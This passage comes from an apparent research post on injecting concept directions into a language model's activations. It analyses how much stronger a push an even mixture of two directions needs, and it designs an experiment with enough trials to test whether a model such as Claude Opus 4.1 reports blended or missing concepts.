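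The effect is modest. If both directions need a push of size 1, an even mixture needs one of size √2 × 2^(−1/p). This is 1 when p is 2 and at most about 1.41 however large p becomes. When p is 2.3, the mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a single direction does.

This result can distinguish certain directions from others chosen at random, which a jump between two regions cannot do. However, the directions include wealth and gender, which may well have parts, so the result is evidence that some directions are privileged, but not that they are primitive. It also suggests a simple reason why a model might miss an injection of two concepts. If the total strength of the injection stays the same, each concept in an even mixture has only 71% of the strength it would have alone, and the model is also slightly less sensitive to the mixture.

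### An experiment with two injected concepts

To test step 4 directly, researchers would inject each concept alone, both at full strength and at the strength it has in the mixture, and then inject the two together. Without the weaker injections, they couldn't tell whether a missing concept had been displaced by the other or was too faint to notice. The prompt should allow for more than one thought, and the scoring should have a separate category for each of the four outcomes. Some pairs should have an obvious blend, such as red and yellow, and others should not.

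The experiment would also need many trials. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported a single concept in about 20% of Lindsey's trials. If mixtures produced usable reports at the same rate, 100 trials would give about 20. Even if none of those reports named a blend, the true share of blended reports could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 reports, or 1,500 trials. Researchers who want a separate answer for each pair of concepts would need that many trials per pair.
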